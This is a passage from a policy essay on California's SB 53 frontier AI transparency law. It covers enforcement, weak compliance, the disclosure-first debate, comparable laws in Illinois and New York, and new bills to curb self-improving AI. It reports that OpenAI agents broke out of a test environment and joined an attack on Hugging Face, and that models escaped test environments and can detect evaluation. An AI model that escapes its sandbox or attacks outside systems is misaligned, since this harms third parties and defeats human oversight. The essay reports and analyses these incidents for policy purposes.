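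The complaint also supports the critics' worry about verification. The state says that even with a subpoena, it received mostly public material and redacted messages describing selected incidents. OpenAI disputes the state's account. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), a company spokesperson said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. He also said the suit singled OpenAI out for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. The case is pending, and no court has tested the state's allegations. Bonta has since joined a state senator in introducing a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

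### Compliance so far

At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. This is partly because the law keeps incident reports confidential, so the public does not know whether the Office of Emergency Services has received any. The companies' summaries of risks from internal use are also confidential, and these are the documents most likely to have mentioned problems like those at OpenAI.

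The frameworks are public, but the law deserves limited credit for their existence. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, before the requirement took effect, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, which Gallagher cites. She describes the framework Anthropic wrote for SB 53 as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, because it was so easy to follow. KQED reported in July that the Future of Life Institute had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines.

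Enforcement may improve as the state gains expertise. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta's office has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce California's new AI laws.

The best example of a framework changing what a company did came in August, when OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks. It paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls, which is roughly what OpenAI had promised in its framework. SB 53 may have contributed by making such promises enforceable, but OpenAI was also dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported OpenAI's public statement that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company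 is unlikely to have accepted this mainly to avoid a $1 million fine.

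## Does a transparency law lead to stronger rules, or take their place?

Many supporters of SB 53 accept that it constrains companies only lightly. They argue that a disclosure law should come first because it produces the evidence and institutions that stronger rules need. Critics worry that after passing a mild law, politicians will announce that they have dealt with AI safety and won't pass stronger rules.

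### The case for disclosure first

The working group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 supplied most of the theory. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) start from an "evidence dilemma", a term they take from an international scientific report on AI safety. A government that acts on thin evidence may impose useless or unnecessary safeguards, but one that waits for better evidence may be unprepared if AI advances suddenly. They recommend "evidence-generating policy", such as public disclosure, access for outside researchers and incident reporting, so that officials learn more about the technology while they decide what else to do.

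If companies publish their own safety tests and results, officials can see which tests predicted later problems and make those compulsory. If California had instead required every large developer in 2025 to pass one official test for bioweapons risk, a dangerous model might have passed. Bommasani and colleagues described the available testing methods as ad hoc and noted that models can often detect when they are being evaluated. Companies could have cited a pass as proof of safety, and would have had less reason to develop a better test.

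SB 1047's critics similarly feared that its fixed computing threshold would end up covering ordinary models while missing smaller, more efficiently trained ones (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). SB 53 also uses a fixed threshold, so it has the same problem. According to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a company could match today's 10^26-operation model in four years with an eighth of the computing power, which would put the new model well below the threshold.

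The political argument for SB 53 is that the realistic alternative in 2025 was no law at all. The Legislature had passed SB 1047, but eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", Mission Local reported, and he vetoed it. SB 53 first passed the Senate 37 to 0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and Newsom signed the final version.

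The Carnegie Endowment restated the sequencing defense in November 2026, after the summer's incidents. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call SB 53 "a critical first step" that should not be "the final chapter". They want California to strengthen independent evaluation, make sure the government hears about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input. Singer was also a lead writer of the California Report, so he is partly judging his own design. The paper's claim that the approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims" is generous, since SB 53 gives officials few means of doing so.

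SB 53 includes the publishing requirements that the California Report asked for, but not the independent verification that the report paired with them. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in the report that transparency "begins with" requirements to publish. They pointed to oil and tobacco companies that had misrepresented critical data while governments were deciding how to regulate them, though they did not accuse AI companies of the same motives.

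They also warned that early policy choices are hard to undo. Defenders of SB 53 can cite this as a reason not to write strict rules too soon, but a weak law can also become hard to change once companies have organized their compliance around it and other states have copied it.

### Where stronger rules have followed

Illinois is the best evidence that a disclosure law can lead to stronger rules. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The laws in California, New York and Illinois otherwise share nearly identical definitions and requirements, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The companies that avoided audits in California will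 therefore probably face them in Illinois.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also says Illinois protects whistleblowers better than California does. But one of its main examples, an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates, is already in SB 53.

California has moved more slowly on audits. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organizations that can assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) refers to "new audit requirements", but these seem to apply to the auditors, and a frontier developer can apparently still choose never to hire one. Two months later the governor's office listed mandatory third-party oversight as a new proposal,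 which suggests that the September laws don't require it.

That proposal came in a set of recommendations on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and have the power to cap recursive self-improvement and to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill that included both outside checks and a shutdown capability. He leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

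Legislators introduced several stronger bills on 7 December, the first day of the new session. Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act would require leading developers to report monthly on how much computing power they use for safety and how much for making models more capable, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) adds that the bill would cap the share of computing power spent on recursive self-improvement and make companies wait before using a new model to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would adjust both limits every quarter.

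A second article, Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), reports that the office could set limits only after a finding that AI is advancing dangerously fast. That would be a much weaker rule than a cap that applied from the start.

Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, proposed a temporary pause on developing self-improving AI. Another of his bills would require continuous oversight by the outside evaluators that SB 813 established, whose services are now optional. A separate proposal, the Assure Act, would put third-party auditors inside major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). The act would also let state officials halt the training of a model in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's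 *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main addition to SB 53's approach |
|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits start in 2028 | Mandatory annual audits |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law | Standards for evaluators and auditors, whose use appears optional |
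| Keeping Human Control of AI Act | Bill | Verified monthly reports; limits on self-improving AI |
| McNerney's bills | Bills | Temporary pause on self-improving AI; continuous outside oversight |
| Assure Act | Bill | Auditors inside companies; emergency power to halt training |

### New York and the fear of a federal ceiling

New York weakened its RAISE Act before it became law. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53. The changes removed the release ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

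New York's signed law is still a little stricter than California's. Companies must describe their safeguards "in detail" (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*) and have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents under SB 53. Without California's law to copy, Hochul might have vetoed the stronger bill. But California legislators had weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry (Winshell, 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*), so concessions that companies won there probably helped shape New York's law too.

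A bigger danger is federal preemption, in which Congress overrides state laws. If Congress copied SB 53 and barred states from going further, the law could no longer be a first step toward stronger state rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) responded to that possibility. A month later, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that some of these laws may still face challenges under the order, but Zhang and colleagues point out that overriding state laws generally takes an act of Congress.

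SB 53 could also become a ceiling even if Congress passes no law. MultiState reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three states' shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". Companies would find one standard cheaper to follow than several, and could use it to argue against stricter rules in any state. But Illinois has already gone further, and OpenAI asked California in August for a stricter law.

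The risk that federal law will block stronger state rules has fallen since 2025. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), none of the three serious federal proposals on frontier AI as of early December 2026 would preempt stronger state laws. All three would create a new regulator with power to block dangerous models. The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Congress has passed none of the three proposals, and a later compromise could still preempt stronger state laws.

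### Did disclosure produce the new bills?

Stronger proposals have followed SB 53, but under the sequencing defense, disclosure is supposed to lead to them by giving legislators evidence they would otherwise lack. There is little sign of this so far. When Newsom signed the September bills, he cited "recent incidents", and his November recommendations refer to dozens of cases in which models escaped test environments and attacked outside systems. Focal News reports that Bonta supports Becker's bill as a way to address the problems behind Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI.

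The most important of those incidents, the attack on Hugging Face, became public through the companies' disclosures, outside SB 53's reporting system. Legislators wrote the December bills before the Office of Emergency Services had published its first summary of incident reports, which is not due until 2027. Officials may have learned something from the confidential summaries that companies send them, but none has publicly cited those summaries as a reason for the new bills.

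Illinois's law probably did not depend on the summer's incidents. The state's regular spring session ends on 31 May, so legislators almost certainly passed SB 315 before Hugging Face disclosed the breach in July. But Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, that Illinois legislators were already considering annual audits. The idea of audits therefore did not come from California's law, though that law may have provided tested definitions to build on.

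SB 53 helped in less direct ways. The Office of Emergency Services now has a year's experience with frontier AI, and Becker wants to give it much larger powers. At the August hearing, an official explained why a major AI attack fell below the reporting threshold, and this showed legislators which part of the law to fix. But they learned this because the law failed to cover the attack, not from anything a company disclosed under it.

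### What did the veto cost?

If the incidents would have produced stronger rules anyway, the years spent on a weaker law look like a greater loss. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. The bill's dates support him, since its reporting duty would have applied from January 2025, about 18 months before OpenAI's agents broke out. Its annual audits would have started in 2026, though OpenAI might not have completed the first one by the summer.

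The reporting rule is less clear. Under the bill's final text, as reproduced by LegiPlex, reportable events included a model autonomously doing something no user had requested and a critical failure of a developer's technical controls. Both descriptions seem to fit agents that were supposed to solve a test but broke into another company instead. But the event also had to demonstrably increase the risk of the mass harm the bill was meant to prevent. SB 53's deception category has a similar requirement, and legal commentators doubted that the Hugging Face incident met it.

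Wiener's claim is therefore plausible but not certain. SB 1047 would have made a report more likely, because it didn't require an injury or proof of deception, and it didn't exclude behavior that a test was designed to elicit. A company would also have had to report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that an incident had occurred. If the irregularities OpenAI detected in May had been enough to support that belief, the Attorney General could have heard about them well before Hugging Face disclosed the attack in July.

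It is harder to show that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the bill would have required companies to take more measures against such losses of control. Companies would have needed safeguards, including a way to shut the model down, before training began. But the bill's ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk did not apply to training or "reasonable evaluation", and OpenAI was evaluating its models when they escaped. To apply the ban, the state would have had to argue that testing dangerous agents in a flawed environment was not reasonable.

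A former OpenAI employee estimated that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by "about two years". That seems about right for audits, which would have begun in California in 2026 under SB 1047 and will begin in Illinois in 2028. Published safety plans and incident reports were delayed by only one year, because SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

The delay is mostly due to Newsom's veto, since he could have signed SB 1047 in 2024. SB 53 caused a delay only if Newsom would have signed a stronger bill in 2025, such as the July draft with audits starting in 2030, and nobody knows whether he would have. His spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, objected to waiting for the threats to arrive, arguing that national security depends on planning a response before an attack.

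Most members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047 declined to comment or did not respond. Two others, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret opposing the bill, and Khanna argued that the federal government was better placed to regulate AI.

### The case for a narrow law, or none

Some commentators think stronger rules would be a mistake. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, prefers SB 53 to the "heavy-handed" SB 1047 because it leaves room for experiments and lets the state base later rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. It also worries that companies will send the state quarterly summaries even when nothing has changed, making useful information harder to find. It warns that if this happens, legislators may turn to "heavier tools". The new bills suggest that legislators have begun to do so, though mainly because of what SB 53 doesn't cover.

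*More on SB 53*, from the newsletter Out of Control, argues that even this law burdens companies of all sizes more than its benefits justify. Its main practical complaint is that the whistleblower protections would let an employee facing dismissal claim to have reported a danger and ask a court to block the dismissal on weak evidence. Any order blocking it would stay in force while the company appealed, so companies might keep people they had good reason to dismiss, or pay them to drop weak claims. The post also notes that low revenue does not make a company's model safer, which many safety advocates would accept as a reason to cover more companies.

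It argued more broadly that the risks were small and that SB 53 would not reduce them much. The first claim looks much weaker after a summer in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on another company. The second is close to what the law's critics in AI safety have said from the start.
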